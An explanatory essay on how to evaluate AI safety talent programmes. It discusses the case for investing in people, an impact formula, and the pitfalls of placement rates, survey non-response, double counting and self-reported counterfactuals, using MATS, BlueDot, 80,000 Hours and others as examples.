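# How to measure whether training and placing people now will help with the AI transition

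## What it means for early work to pay off through people

AI talent programmes are fellowships, courses and advising services that prepare people to work on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence, and help them find jobs. Most last less than six months. Funders have put at least $70 million into them so far, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). Organisers and funders often justify the money by what participants will do years later, in companies, ministries and research institutes, when societies have to decide how to handle AI systems far more capable than today's. Most of those decisions have not been made yet, so anyone testing this justification must first state it precisely enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

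MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe in detail what the decisions might be. They argue that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They use "grand challenge" to mean a development during that period that forces consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that run on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose interests may count morally. They worry most about the pace. They calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis.

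MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation can start now. They propose software that checks arguments and makes forecasts, rules that let civil servants use the best AI models, better specifications of how AI systems should behave, and early agreements on space. Their list also includes preparing people, because whoever holds power when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives will decide partly on what they already know, and may not learn fast enough once change speeds up. Terms of office last years, so early action can affect who is in office at the critical time. They also want a few people with deep knowledge of each challenge, even for technologies such as nanotechnology, where they see limited value in preparing now. They present people as one useful preparation among several, and do not claim that people are the main result of early work.

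### The case for people

That stronger claim comes from Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*. Allan Dafoe, who helped found the field of AI governance, starts with an important decision by a chief executive, a general or a head of state, and asks what assets earlier research could supply for it. Under what he calls the product model, the asset is a written answer to a specific question, much as vaccine research yields a vaccine. Under his field-building model, most of the value comes from the competence, credibility and contacts that researchers gain, and from the junior people who have been screened, trained and placed in the field.

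Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. He gives no data for this judgement. The 80% also covers the prestige and networks of a whole field, so it is not an estimate of what placing individuals achieves.

Dafoe's main reason is that plans go out of date. He writes that a blueprint for the international control of AI, drafted many years ahead, is "almost guaranteed to fail", since it depends on technical and diplomatic details that nobody yet knows. But the people who tried to draft it will have learned things they can apply to whatever situation comes. Dafoe's example is the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to bring nuclear weapons under international control. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Bush and Oppenheimer. General Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch,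 who had to argue for it, distorted it and advocated it poorly. Dafoe concludes that experts must be on hand, ready to adapt, and trusted by the people with power. The case suggests that individuals can change an outcome, but it is a weaker argument for training more experts, because the plan failed even though experts were available.

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord argued more generally that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so early research may address the wrong risk or use a method that later tools make obsolete. This "nearsightedness" is less of a problem for influence, money, skills and committed supporters, because people can redirect them. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on setting a better direction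 could produce ten times as much.

Those ratios assumed a long wait. In the expert survey he cited, respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his own median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation dramatically, was 2038, only twelve years away. With a shorter wait, a proposal has less time to go out of date and a trainee has less time to rise to a senior position, and both weaken the case for investing in people.

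Funders and advisers nonetheless act on the theory. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025), a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, called talent one of the most robust bets available while so much about strategy remains unclear. He added that participants often go on to train others. In the same year, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, narrowed its focus to helping people work on the AI transition while laws and norms were still unsettled.

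### What else might last

Ideas might outlast the people who had them. In Dafoe's own nuclear history, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee why the world would need to control them. Ord gives another example in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, somebody eventually realised that they could saw the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes would see it. Anyone can use such an idea once it exists, which favours the product model. But according to Ord, the idea came only after people had thought about the problem for a long time, which is a reason to keep people working on such problems.

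The two accounts are hard to separate in practice. Dafoe accepts that the best way to build a field may be to concentrate on good research products. Ord allows that early research can win the academic credibility that brings others in. He also reports Owen Cotton-Barratt's hedging argument that if the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each piece of early work counts for more. Where an early paper seems to have shaped a late decision, an evaluator has to find out whether the paper itself influenced the decision or whether its author was by then advising the decision-maker.

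Early work may also pay off through institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expected major new ones by around 2027. A clause that lasts that long will still be in force after whoever drafted it has retired.

Most of the eight proposals in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* are for tools or new organisations. They include tests of the character of AI systems, software for negotiation, and training data that might make AI capable of large-scale strategic reasoning three to six months sooner. One proposal depends on people. It is for a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would refuse to work for developers that cross agreed red lines. Forethought expects these researchers to lose much or most of their leverage once AI research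 is fully automated, so a person's position can go out of date, as a policy paper can.

Finally, early work may have no lasting effect, because aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that reliably acts as people intend) might solve the remaining problems better than any earlier effort could. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for cases such as the manual search for new drugs, where later AI would far outdo the early work. They reject it as a general rule, because some challenges will arrive before AI can manage them and some opportunities will close. Applied to talent programmes, the objection is that a trained human adviser adds little if every official has an excellent AI adviser. Their partial answer is that officials may distrust AI advice or be slow to adopt it. They add that officials often choose human advisers for loyalty and personal acquaintance, which should also lower expectations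 of what expertise alone can do.

### From programme to outcome

The people theory holds only if a programme changes someone's career, the new career leads to a relevant role, an important decision arises there, and the person improves the outcome. Each step involves a comparison with what would have happened without the programme or the person.

Programmes most often report placements, which are participants who take up a role the programme counts as a success. Suppose 30 of 60 participants take up such roles, but 18 of them would have done so anyway. The placement rate is 50%, but the programme is responsible for only 12 of the placements, or 20 percentage points. If 10% of rejected applicants reach similar roles, the gap between them and participants is 40 points. Half of that gap is a selection effect, which comes from whom the programme admitted rather than what it did.

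The whole chain fits in one line, for the expected value that a programme adds through one participant:

**E = Δp × h × d × v**

- Δp is the rise in the participant's chance of holding a relevant role.
- h is the chance that an important decision arises while the person is in post.
- d is the change in that decision's chance of going well, compared with whoever would otherwise have held the role.
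- v is the value of its going well.

Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any term is zero. Some terms can also be negative. A programme may draw someone away from a path that would have led to a better post (negative Δp), or replace a good decision-maker with a worse one (negative d).

The formula omits the benefit of training people who would have reached the same post anyway but make better decisions because of it. A programme that claims this benefit would have to estimate it separately. The formula also describes an average participant, although a few people may account for most of the total impact.

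### A cohort of sixty

With invented values of Δp = 0.2, h = 0.3 and d = 0.05, a cohort of 60 puts 12 additional people into relevant roles. On average, 3.6 of them face an important decision while in post. Each raises the chance of a good result by five percentage points, so the cohort produces an expected 0.18 additional good results.

This can still be worth paying for. A funder who valued one improved decision at $100 million would value the cohort at $18 million. But most cohorts would not improve any decisions. Each participant has a 0.003 chance of turning a decision that would have gone badly into one that goes well. If the participants' chances are independent, the probability that none of the 60 does so is 0.997 to the power of 60, or about 84%. The chances are actually linked, because a single crisis can bring decisions to many alumni at once or to none of them, and this makes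 it even more likely that a cohort improves no decisions.

So a cohort with no success is very weak evidence against the theory. Someone who started with even odds between these numbers and no effect at all should still give the theory about a 46% chance after one cohort with no success. Even if the theory is right, it would take 17 cohorts, or roughly 1,000 people, to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

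Apparent successes also mislead. If 30 alumni held relevant posts, including the 18 who would have been there anyway, they would be present for about nine important decisions. If half of these would have gone well without the programme, its organisers could point to four or five good decisions, even though the programme would have caused almost none of them.

### What would count against the theory

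Final outcomes are too rare and ambiguous to establish whether training and placing people helped, so each link between the training and those outcomes needs its own test. There are more cases to measure at the early links. For example, a study that pooled several cohorts could detect a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of people holding relevant roles.

Δp would look close to zero if near-miss applicants, who scored just below the admission line, held relevant roles as often as participants who scored just above it. The comparison has to continue for years, because a fellow who takes a policy post and leaves after six months counts as a placement but will seldom be in the post when a decision comes.

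The theory would fail at h if alumni left before important decisions arose, or held posts where those decisions never reached them. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* divides a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon, by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. On those figures, someone who needs ten years to become senior will probably arrive too late. Ord's own forecast allows more time. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value.

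It would count as evidence against d if offices with alumni made much the same decisions as similar offices without them, or if employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good (replaceability). Alumni might also have influence but use it for something else. In the comments on Hazell's post, Michael Dickens granted that Horizon, a fellowship that places people in US policy, was good at getting talented fellows into important positions, but he doubted that they would use those positions to reduce existential risk. tlevin replied that the better measure was where fellows end up shortly after the programme, together with a subjective judgement of how good they are. That reply mainly concerns Δp and leaves Dickens's doubt largely unanswered.

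At v, evidence that the improved decisions were easy to reverse, or that later AI advice would have corrected the mistakes anyway, would count against the theory. This evidence will come last, and until then evaluators have to rely on surrogates, which are early outcomes used to predict later ones. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. People also disagree about whether v is positive or negative. Holly Elmore, another commenter on Hazell's post, thought Horizon was basically good but recruitment for the AI company Anthropic was bad, and said she would not be surprised if talent spending had a negative return. If she is right about such roles, a programme that fills more of them does more harm.

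## Recording where participants end up

Most estimates of Δp start from a placement rate, so any error in recording where participants went also affects the estimate of the programme's effect.

### Building a placement rate

Suppose a fellowship accepts 50 people. Forty of them finish, 30 answer a survey a year later, and 21 of those say they work on AI safety. The fellowship could report that 70% of respondents work in the field, or 53% of those who finished, or 42% of those it accepted. Only the last figure covers everyone the funder paid for. It is also a minimum, since some of the people who did not answer may work in the field.

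The timing of the survey also matters. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, says its most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically appear six to 18 months after the programme, so a survey in the first few months will miss most of them. An early survey also doesn't show how long people stay. If 30 fellows take up relevant roles and all remain for three years, they spend 90 person-years in those roles. If half of those remaining leave at the end of each year, the total over the same three years is about 53. Both groups would have the same placement rate at six months, but h would be lower for the second.

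Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as success. These could include a job at an AI safety organisation, independent research on a grant, a doctorate, a second fellowship, or a job at an AI company outside its safety teams. Programmes such as MATS and the London-based LASR Labs report the share of alumni who work in AI safety, which is a broader category than the relevant roles in the formula. For example, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks on a personal grant may do excellent work but never be near a decision by a minister or a chief executive.

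Surveys can collect details of what people do, but only from those who answer. Public profiles cover some of the others, though they may show little more than a job title and can be out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a web page from a research fellowship in Cambridge, names 27 of more than 200 fellows, with their employers, and gives no placement rate. It lists one 2023 fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile of her on the same page places her at Microsoft. ERA said it did not intend an earlier post about its former fellows as proof of impact, and a list like this cannot serve as proof.

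BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, followed up on the 342 people it had accepted onto its 2022 AI alignment course. Its staff looked for all of them on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 36% of those accepted (BlueDot rounded this to 37%). From the application forms, they estimated that 18 of the 123 were already working in the field when they were accepted and that the other 105 had entered it since.

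This count is better than most because people who left no trace count as outside the field rather than being excluded. However, BlueDot's own staff judged whose work qualified, which weakens the count. The rise of 31 percentage points also includes everyone who would have entered the field over those two years without the course.

The choice of outcome also changes the apparent cost per success. BlueDot put the cost of the 2022 course at £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,220 for each graduate working in the field, or £1,430 for each graduate who entered it after being accepted onto the course.

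### What programmes publish

Few programmes publish enough for an outsider to repeat such a calculation. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, audited what 17 of them had published. She used AI to find and extract their claims, then checked every figure against the live page. The 17 include technical programmes such as MATS, ARENA and LASR Labs, and policy programmes such as Talos and Horizon.

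Two of the 17 published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and two published caveats next to their headline figure. One published the full cost per outcome, including overheads such as staff time. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran, and none had published any comparison group.

Fixing the measures in advance matters because the same cohort can produce very different rates depending on how outcomes are defined. A programme that chooses its definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the highest rate, perhaps without noticing. Readers also need the response rate to tell whether a percentage describes nearly all the alumni or a small group of enthusiasts.

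Some of the highest figures came with the least explanation. LASR Labs' figure, that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, appeared only in recruitment posts. Talos gave 70% in a donation appeal, although it published the count, 58 of 83. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving a denominator or method. It had published a much more careful count for its 2022 course. Thomas-Walters also found organisations whose figures differed from one page to another. She did not name them, and thought they had most likely updated some pages and not others.

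The audit covers only what programmes publish, so it cannot show how much they or their funders know privately. Kidd said in a reply that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not shared the investigations publicly. They may be good, but outsiders cannot check how Coefficient Giving defined success or treated missing alumni, and other programmes cannot learn from the work. Coefficient Giving has noted that applicants for its career grants monitor outcomes in widely different ways, and it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

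ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. By its own account, the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who did not answer, a full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good settled its outcome measures before it sent the alumni survey, though not before the bootcamps ran. It therefore could not choose definitions to suit the survey answers, but its staff may already have known informally how many alumni were doing well. The assessment has no comparison group yet, and ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

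### People who do not answer

The alumni survey that MATS published in 2024 is old, but it is detailed enough to show how much non-response can matter. It covered the first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46%, which implies a total of about 157. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (methods for keeping AI systems in check even if they are not aligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these are the 78% that MATS reported as working on alignment.

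The true rate for all alumni depends on the 54% who did not answer. If none of them worked on alignment, the rate would be 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If all of them did, it would be 36% plus 54%, or about 90%. More generally, if a share r of alumni answer and a share p of those report a success, the true rate lies between

**rp** and **rp + (1 − r)**

The gap between these limits is always 1 − r, the share who did not answer. Surveying ten times as many alumni at the same response rate would still leave a gap of 54 points.

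Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents worked on alignment half as often as respondents, the overall rate would be about 57%. People who have left a field may ignore its surveys, but so may people with demanding jobs in it, and we can't tell from the response rate alone which group is larger.

In a correction to its report, MATS said that three alumni from the cohorts it covered had reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two of them first responded in September 2024, too late for the published statistics, so the report's figure of 1.4% for capabilities work represents one person. Survey researchers sometimes use late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond. Two people are far too few for an estimate, but they are a reason to doubt that the alumni who never responded resemble those who answered first.

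The alumni also classified themselves. One of the three who chose "capabilities" described the work as AI "safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, and another as alignment and pretraining (the main stage of training a large model) at Anthropic. A different respondent was a postdoc who researched other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Someone else classifying these people might have put any of them in a different category. With 72 respondents, moving three people changes the rate by about four percentage points.

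MATS has published other figures since, using different groups and different definitions:

| Source | Whom it counted | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 respondents | Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% |
| MATS, 2024 survey | The same 72 | The above, plus independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Extension scholars, about five months later | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
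| MATS, 2025 recruitment post | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security | 80% |
| MATS, recruitment post for summer 2026 | Alumni | Direct work in AI safety or security | About 80% |

The 78% figure covers alignment research, while the later ones add security, and neither recruitment post explains how MATS obtained its number. The rise to 80% is therefore not evidence that alumni stay in the field. The extension figure of 61% comes from scholars who had already continued beyond the main programme. Another 22% of them were doing some safety-related work, so a looser definition would have raised the figure to about 83%.

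In a 2026 reply to the audit, Kidd still pointed readers to the 2024 survey, including alumni's views on what would have happened without MATS, and said MATS was working on an updated analysis. The new figures would be much easier to interpret with a response rate and a fixed follow-up date, even if the headline figure stayed at 80%.

### Counting from public profiles

Someone outside the programmes can avoid the low response rate by looking up alumni. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay compiled 647 profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships. He chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, ERA, Talos and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) fellowship. He found people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn.

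Thomas-Walters dates Clay's post to January 2024, but it probably appeared in the winter of 2025–26. A reader commenting on it compared Clay's count with the 446 alumni that MATS claimed when recruiting for summer 2026. Clay found 218 MATS profiles, although MATS had only about 157 alumni from its programmes up to summer 2023. The date matters because a count made in early 2024 would have recorded many of these people within months of their fellowship.

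Clay reported that around 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profit organisations. He used AI tools to extract information from the profiles, then judged whether each person's work counted as AI safety. When a commenter asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He described the result as directional and urged readers not to treat it as a conclusion.

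Clay's figure matches the one MATS had reported, which he found encouraging, but the match adds little evidence that either is accurate. About a third of his profiles came from MATS, and both counts probably miss people who have lost touch with the field.

His method also has non-response. He estimated that the profiles represented between a third and a half of all alumni, because the rest had not mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. If he found half of the alumni and 80% of those worked in AI safety, the same calculation as for the MATS survey puts the true rate between 40% and 90%. If he found a third, the range is 27% to 93%. These limits assume that he classified everyone correctly, so the real uncertainty is wider.

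The missing profiles may well differ from the ones he found. A commenter suggested that alumni who had left AI safety would have less reason to list a fellowship their new employers wouldn't recognise. Senior people in the field might also remove it to avoid unwanted messages, but the commenter thought this less likely. If the missing alumni are more likely to have left AI safety, 80% is too high.

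Coverage also seems to vary between fellowships. Clay found 62 profiles for Talos, which counted 83 alumni in its donation appeal, but only 84 for ERA, which has had more than 200 fellows. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different dates, but it suggests that his overall rate gives extra weight to fellowships whose alumni tend to list them on their profiles.

A broad category can hide the distinction that matters most to a funder. One commenter asked how many alumni worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, and how many of those were in capabilities roles. Clay had earlier estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at such companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. People disagree about whether such jobs do good or harm, so a published breakdown would let each funder apply its own view.

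### Several fellowships, one career

Clay also found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. Twelve per cent had attended one before the fellowship that put them in his dataset, and 11% afterwards. These shares are probably too low, because he thought people were less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn.

Of the alumni he found, 20% of those from ERA went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of those from MATS. An early check on ERA's alumni would therefore include a good number still in training. Whether they count as placements again depends on the definition, and a programme could reasonably report them separately.

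Clay thought so many repeat fellowships did not look very efficient, but others were less worried. One commenter compared them to the several internships a student might do before settling on a career, and another pointed out that some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change fields, while others need three.

When people attend several fellowships and each programme counts them as its own success, the programmes' combined total will exceed the number of people placed. The 647 people in Clay's dataset had attended at least 786 fellowships. If 80% of them worked in AI safety, and that share was the same for people who attended one fellowship and people who attended several, the programmes could claim at least 629 placements for only 518 people. A funder who added up these claims would overstate the number of people placed by at least a fifth.

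A shared database could remove the double counting. Kairos, one of the organisations in the audit, is building one called Talent Commons to hold information about participants and job applicants who consent. It would also help if programmes recorded which fellowships their applicants had already attended.

### Assessment by outsiders

AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018 on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, an outside consultancy. According to Thomas-Walters, the camp is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an external assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate.

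Arb looked for participants who became much more involved in AI safety research after the camp. This is a stricter test than whether someone works in the field now, because it excludes people who were already established researchers. But Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more involved "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research". An outside assessor can apply a definition more consistently than a programme's own staff, and has less reason to choose a generous one.

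Thomas-Walters took the camp as a sign that programmes with less funding are assessed more rigorously. Kidd thought the camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while richer programmes had little incentive to do the same. Both views could be right, and Kidd's implies that funders could get better evidence by asking for it. They do not always insist on it at present. Kairos, for example, raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people.

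Kidd also questioned whether outsiders could judge the quality of the work. He argued that an assessor would need to understand AI safety research and strategy closely, that few people do, and that simple proxies could mislead. This concern is fair when deciding which research matters, but it applies much less to a placement count, where the assessor mainly has to find people, apply a written definition and report how many are missing.

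### Following people for longer

None of these counts covers a long enough period to test the whole theory. A programme whose alumni are meant to influence decisions in the 2030s needs something closer to a tracer study, which contacts the same graduates repeatedly over many years. Scholarship funders use such studies to see whether former scholars stay in a field and how senior they become.

Tracking participants for many years could replace some of the guesses in the formula with observations. It could show how many alumni still hold relevant roles after five or ten years, how long it takes to reach a senior position, and who was in the job when a particular decision came up. It would also show whether people who left came back later with more experience. Clay listed retention after one, two and three years as a question his dataset could already help answer.

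The main difficulty is keeping in touch with participants. Even if 90% of those who answered one annual survey also answered the next, only about 35% of the original group would remain after ten rounds. With no information about the other 65%, the true rate of any outcome for the whole group could lie anywhere in a range 65 percentage points wide. Public records can fill part of the gap, especially for senior posts, because it is much easier to find out whether someone became a minister than whether they are a thoughtful adviser in a large department. A long study that relies on such records will therefore tend to miss alumni who are less well known.

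Waiting longer does not remove the selection effect either. A scholarship that is good at picking future ministers will have ministers among its alumni after 20 years even if it did nothing to help them.

Long studies also describe programmes as they used to be. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records for its 2022 course, and it has since changed the curriculum, how it recruits teachers and how it checks whether people do the reading. The 2022 participants can still be worth following, but their careers are an uncertain guide to what the current course will achieve.

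AI programmes may not have time to collect 20 years of results. AI Safety Camp, the oldest in the audit, would reach that point in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. Funders will have to decide using much shorter records. Checking every accepted participant at fixed points, say after 18 months, three years and five years, would at least let funders compare cohorts on the same terms and see early whether people were leaving.

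## Asking people what changed their careers

Even a complete record of where participants ended up would not show how many would have got there anyway. The cheapest way to find out is to ask participants what they think they would have done without the programme. Their answers are called self-reported counterfactuals.

Since at least 2014, 80,000 Hours has asked people what changed their careers. Most of the people it reaches read its articles or listen to its podcast without ever applying for anything, so there are no rejected applicants to compare them with. Its staff have instead counted "plan changes", which are changes in someone's career or career plans that the person credits to the organisation.

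### From an answer to a counted change

In January 2014, 80,000 Hours asked its users whether it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and urged them to be "brutally honest". Of the 206 people who responded, 66 said yes and described their plans before and after in a few sentences. Staff counted a change if the person's confidence in a mission, cause or next step had moved by at least 20 percentage points, the person credited 80,000 Hours, and the claim was plausible. They rejected five of the 66 and added four other responses, for a total of 65.

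This definition measured intentions. In an example from staff, someone puts a 55% chance on going to medical school, reads an article and raises it to 75%. That counted as a significant plan change, although medical school was the most likely outcome both before and after. Only 28 of the people counted said they had already taken significant steps, such as starting a new job.

In 2019 the organisation adopted a stricter measure, the criteria-based plan change. The person must have taken a different job or graduate course, and there must be at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours' programmes. Todd (2021) reported 188 of these in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*. 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) reported the same number under a different definition, so the two figures don't show a trend.

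80,000 Hours advertised its 2022 user survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and website, and on social media. It also emailed everyone it had advised, some applicants it had turned down for advice, and people who had already told staff that the organization had helped them get a job. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. In the invitation, 80,000 Hours asked about bad influences as well as good ones, estimated that the survey would take 20 minutes, and made every question optional.

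According to results quoted by Vaidehi, a reader who asked 80,000 Hours staff how they rated plan changes, 1,021 respondents said the organisation had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria for a plan change. Staff read the responses and judged 19 cases the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive, based on how much difference 80,000 Hours seemed to have made and how promising the new career looked. The 266 changes covered many different problems, so none of these totals is a count of people who moved into AI work.

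The 30% threshold also makes the 266 easy to misread. Suppose every one of these people judged their own case correctly. If each put the chance at exactly 30%, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes and the other 186 would have happened anyway. If each was certain, it would have caused all 266. More generally, if person i has a chance qᵢ of not having made the change without the programme, the expected number of changes caused is the sum of those chances:

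**C = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ**

The threshold also leaves out small effects. If 100 people each put the chance at 20%, we would expect 20 changes, but the threshold would exclude all 100 people. Publishing how many respondents chose each probability level would let readers calculate the expected total themselves.

80,000 Hours recruited respondents in a way that suits finding as many plan changes as possible, but is much less suited to estimating how common they are. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements and ignored them, and staff deliberately contacted people they expected to report a change. Even if all 266 cases are genuine, they cannot be used to calculate a success rate for the website or the podcast.

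### How staff check the answers

One simple check is to remove people who have already been counted. In the survey that closed in early 2015, 85 of 218 respondents said yes to the question about changed plans, and staff removed 13 whom they had counted the year before. Staff noted that five of the 13 seemed to have made a second significant change since then, so this check requires deciding whether to count people or changes.

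Judging how much 80,000 Hours mattered is harder. Staff studied the cases that looked most valuable at greater length and sometimes revised their conclusions. In the 2020 review, Todd reported 12 new "top plan changes" but a net gain of 11, because staff re-evaluated an earlier one and decided it no longer met the criteria.

The staff member who was responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022 described several limits of these case studies. They took hundreds of hours and covered events years in the past. Raters often disagreed with each other, and the same rater could judge a case differently at another time. Staff usually questioned people directly, which may have encouraged polite answers, and they could not publish the cases. The staff member had found no single measure good enough to guide the organisation and preferred to weigh several sources against each other.

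Poor agreement between raters matters for the survey too. The raters who graded the 266 responses had less information than a full case study provides, so there is little reason to expect that they agreed more often. Two people could grade the same responses independently at almost no extra cost, and 80,000 Hours could publish how often they agreed without identifying anyone.

### What 80,000 Hours reports now

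The 80,000 Hours review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives no new count of criteria-based plan changes. Staff kept the review short and acknowledged that this made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. It contains placements, ratings and results from other organisations' surveys. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, adds a survey of 91 employers. The main figures from the two documents are these:

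| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness rating for advising calls, 2024 | 6.03 out of 7 | Whether people acted on the advice |
| People known to have found an opportunity on the job board in 2024 | 142 | Whether they would have found it elsewhere |
| New job board placements learned of through the employer survey | About 181 | What the recruits would otherwise have done |
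| Headhunting cases in 2025, up to the review, in which the employer had not been considering the candidate | 15 | Whether the candidate would have found an equally useful job |

Employers know who else applied for a job, so they can answer questions that recruits can't. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the job board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates. But an employer seldom knows whether a recruit would have found the vacancy on another website, or which job they would have taken instead. Asking both the employer and the recruit about the same hire would tell an evaluator more.

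Another advantage of the headhunting figure is that it rests on facts someone could check. Staff counted a case only if the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. A respondent's "30% chance", by contrast, is a guess about events that never happened. 80,000 Hours also concluded that these roles would probably have stayed unfilled. That conclusion needs more evidence, because an employer who had never heard of one candidate might still have hired another.

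The review also cites the 2024 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. When asked what had been important in getting them involved, 59% of respondents mentioned 80,000 Hours, making it the most common answer. When asked what had most increased their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned it, and only personal connections were mentioned more often.

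Because another organisation ran the survey, respondents had less reason to flatter 80,000 Hours. But many had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, and when the analysts excluded them, the 59% fell to about 53%. Respondents could also choose as many influences as they liked. The results are good evidence that 80,000 Hours reaches a large part of the movement and that people there value it, but they do not show how many respondents would be in different jobs without it.

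### Asking successful people how they got there

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose about 200 people whose careers already looked valuable and asked what had led them there. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the aim was to make better grants to the groups and projects that bring people into such work. Most respondents worked on, or were interested in, problems that could affect the very long-term future, including risks from AI.

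To choose whom to survey, Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity for names. As a rough test, it asked them to include someone if they would rather their second-favourite organisation lost a $150,000 donation than see that person barred from the field for ever. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded, and each could claim $200 or direct it to a charity. The survey probably took them about three hours.

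Missing answers are a small problem, since 89% responded, but the choice of whom to invite is a bigger one. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. People tend to know those who have passed through their own organisation, so the advice on whom to invite may have made these organisations look more influential than they were.

Open Philanthropy first asked open questions. Respondents listed anything since the age of 11 that had significantly increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important factors. They saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups only after answering these questions, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Finally, they named the three that had helped most.

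The order of the questions matters because a list reminds people of some influences and not others. Respondents gave 867 top factors in the open questions, including supportive families and a naturally open mind, and fewer than half were clearly connected with effective altruism. If the survey had begun with the list, readers could easily have credited the movement's organisations with almost all of the influence on respondents' careers.

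Several influences did well however Open Philanthropy asked the question: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Respondents credited organisations with 60–70% of the impact they attributed to the 34 listed items, written works with 20–30%, and groups and other places for discussion with 10–20%. When Rose used the open answers about top factors to include conversations with particular people, those conversations received roughly 30% of the credit.

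Before the survey, its designers thought that a few community-building efforts might have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. The ratings suggested a flatter distribution, with the best influences scoring about 40 times as much as the worst. This may be partly because of the scoring, which gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped", and ten for "helped a lot". An event that transformed someone's career could therefore score at most ten times as much as one that helped slightly, even if the true gap was far larger.

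The results are also old. Rose thought most of the influences they captured dated from 2015 to 2018, before MATS or most of the other current AI fellowships existed. In a 2023 discussion, staff at 80,000 Hours said Open Philanthropy had not repeated the survey. The survey's methods remain useful, but its rankings are a poor guide to which AI programmes to fund now.

### What MATS alumni credited to the programme

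In its 2024 alumni survey, which 72 people answered, MATS asked about particular outcomes. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. MATS reported that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

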